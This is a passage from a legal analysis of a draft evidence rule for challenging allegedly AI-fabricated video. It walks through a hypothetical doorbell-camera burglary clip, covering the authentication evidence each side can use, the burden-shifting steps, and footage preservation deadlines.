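The defendant's lawyer gives notice before trial and then needs evidence that the video was fabricated. The defendant's sworn denial should not be enough, because it is equally consistent with a genuine recording of somebody else. Phone records that place him across town should not be enough either, unless the clip shows his face so clearly that a lookalike is improbable. An alibi contradicts the prosecution's claim about who is in the video, but the draft rule requires a reason to think that AI made the video.

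Three pieces of evidence could help either side:

| Evidence | If it is missing | If it exists | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring's signature on the file | Almost no weight for a clip sent by text. Some weight if the neighbor insists that the file is an untouched download | Strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since Ring exported it | Anyone with the file can run the check. The neighbor can download a new copy |
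| An event log entry for 9:40 p.m. | Strong evidence for the defense if the log still lists other events from that evening | Good evidence that the camera recorded something then | The neighbor, or police with his consent or a warrant. The defense can subpoena him |
| A second camera showing the man | Little weight, because the camera may have missed him | Strong evidence for the prosecution if the clocks agree | Whoever asks its owner before the recording expires. Either side can also subpoena the owner |

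The log deserves the most attention at the first step. Suppose the judge starts by assuming that one disputed clip in 20 is fake, or odds of 1 to 19. If a missing log entry is ten times as likely with a fake as with a genuine clip, the odds rise to 10 to 19, or about a 34% chance that the clip is fake. If the motion detector described earlier also flags the clip, which is about 3.45 times as likely for a fake, the odds rise to 34.5 to 19, or about 64%. The one-in-20 and tenfold figures are invented, and the detector would probably be less useful on doorbell video. At this stage, the draft requires only that a reasonable person could be persuaded that the clip is fake, even if the judge is not.

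The detector's flag might be more trouble than it is worth. A companion proposal, draft Rule 707, would ordinarily require an expert when a party offers AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The defendant would therefore usually need an expert to persuade the judge that the detector is reliable before the jury could hear its result. By contrast, the defendant could show that a log entry is missing with only the neighbor's phone and a few questions.

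If the judge finds the showing sufficient, the prosecutor must persuade her that the clip is probably authentic. The neighbor's testimony that he recognizes the garage will ordinarily not be enough. A file that Ring's page verifies, an officer's video of the log entry on the neighbor's phone, and footage from a second camera showing the same jacket 43 seconds later would almost certainly be enough. If the officer collected these on the first morning, any hearing would be short, and the defendant's lawyer might not ask for one.

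The new procedure would not apply if the neighbor faked the burglary without AI, for example by having a friend put on a gray jacket and force the door, or by sending a genuine clip from October 6 as if it were from October 13. The judge would apply the ordinary low standard, even though the defendant would be just as innocent. The defendant could show the jury the second camera's video of the friend leaving the neighbor's house, but could not use it to hold the prosecutor to the higher standard of proof.

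The draft could also work against a defendant who has home footage of his own. Suppose he offers a doorbell clip of himself bringing in a parcel at 9:38 p.m., and the prosecutor produces evidence that AI made it. A judge who thought the clip 45% likely to be genuine would have to keep it from the jury, even though a clip with that chance of being genuine might well have created a reasonable doubt. One committee member warned in May that the draft would create an asymmetry between prosecution and defense. Courts might allow an exception under a defendant's constitutional right to present a defense, but writing one into the rule would be better.

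The draft does not limit what lawyers can suggest to jurors without support. The committee left that to existing rules, so even a defendant who clears the first step may be unable to present a coherent account to the jury. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson*, a federal appeals decision that upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages when he had not connected the demonstration to his case. But in a trial Mitchell describes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the court let a defense lawyer question an agent about possible AI manipulation of a video even though the lawyer could offer no support for the theory.

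Notice under the draft rule can come too late to save home footage. If the neighbor's Ring account keeps video for 60 days, the October 13 recording expires on December 12. Notice in January would be reasonable for a spring trial, but by then the company's copy and perhaps the second camera's would be gone, unless the police had asked for them to be preserved. The draft gives the defendant no right to see the neighbor's account or to make anyone save the recording. His lawyer should write to the neighbor, Ring and the owner of the corner camera within days of the arrest, asking them to save the footage, and ask the judge for an order if any of them refuses.
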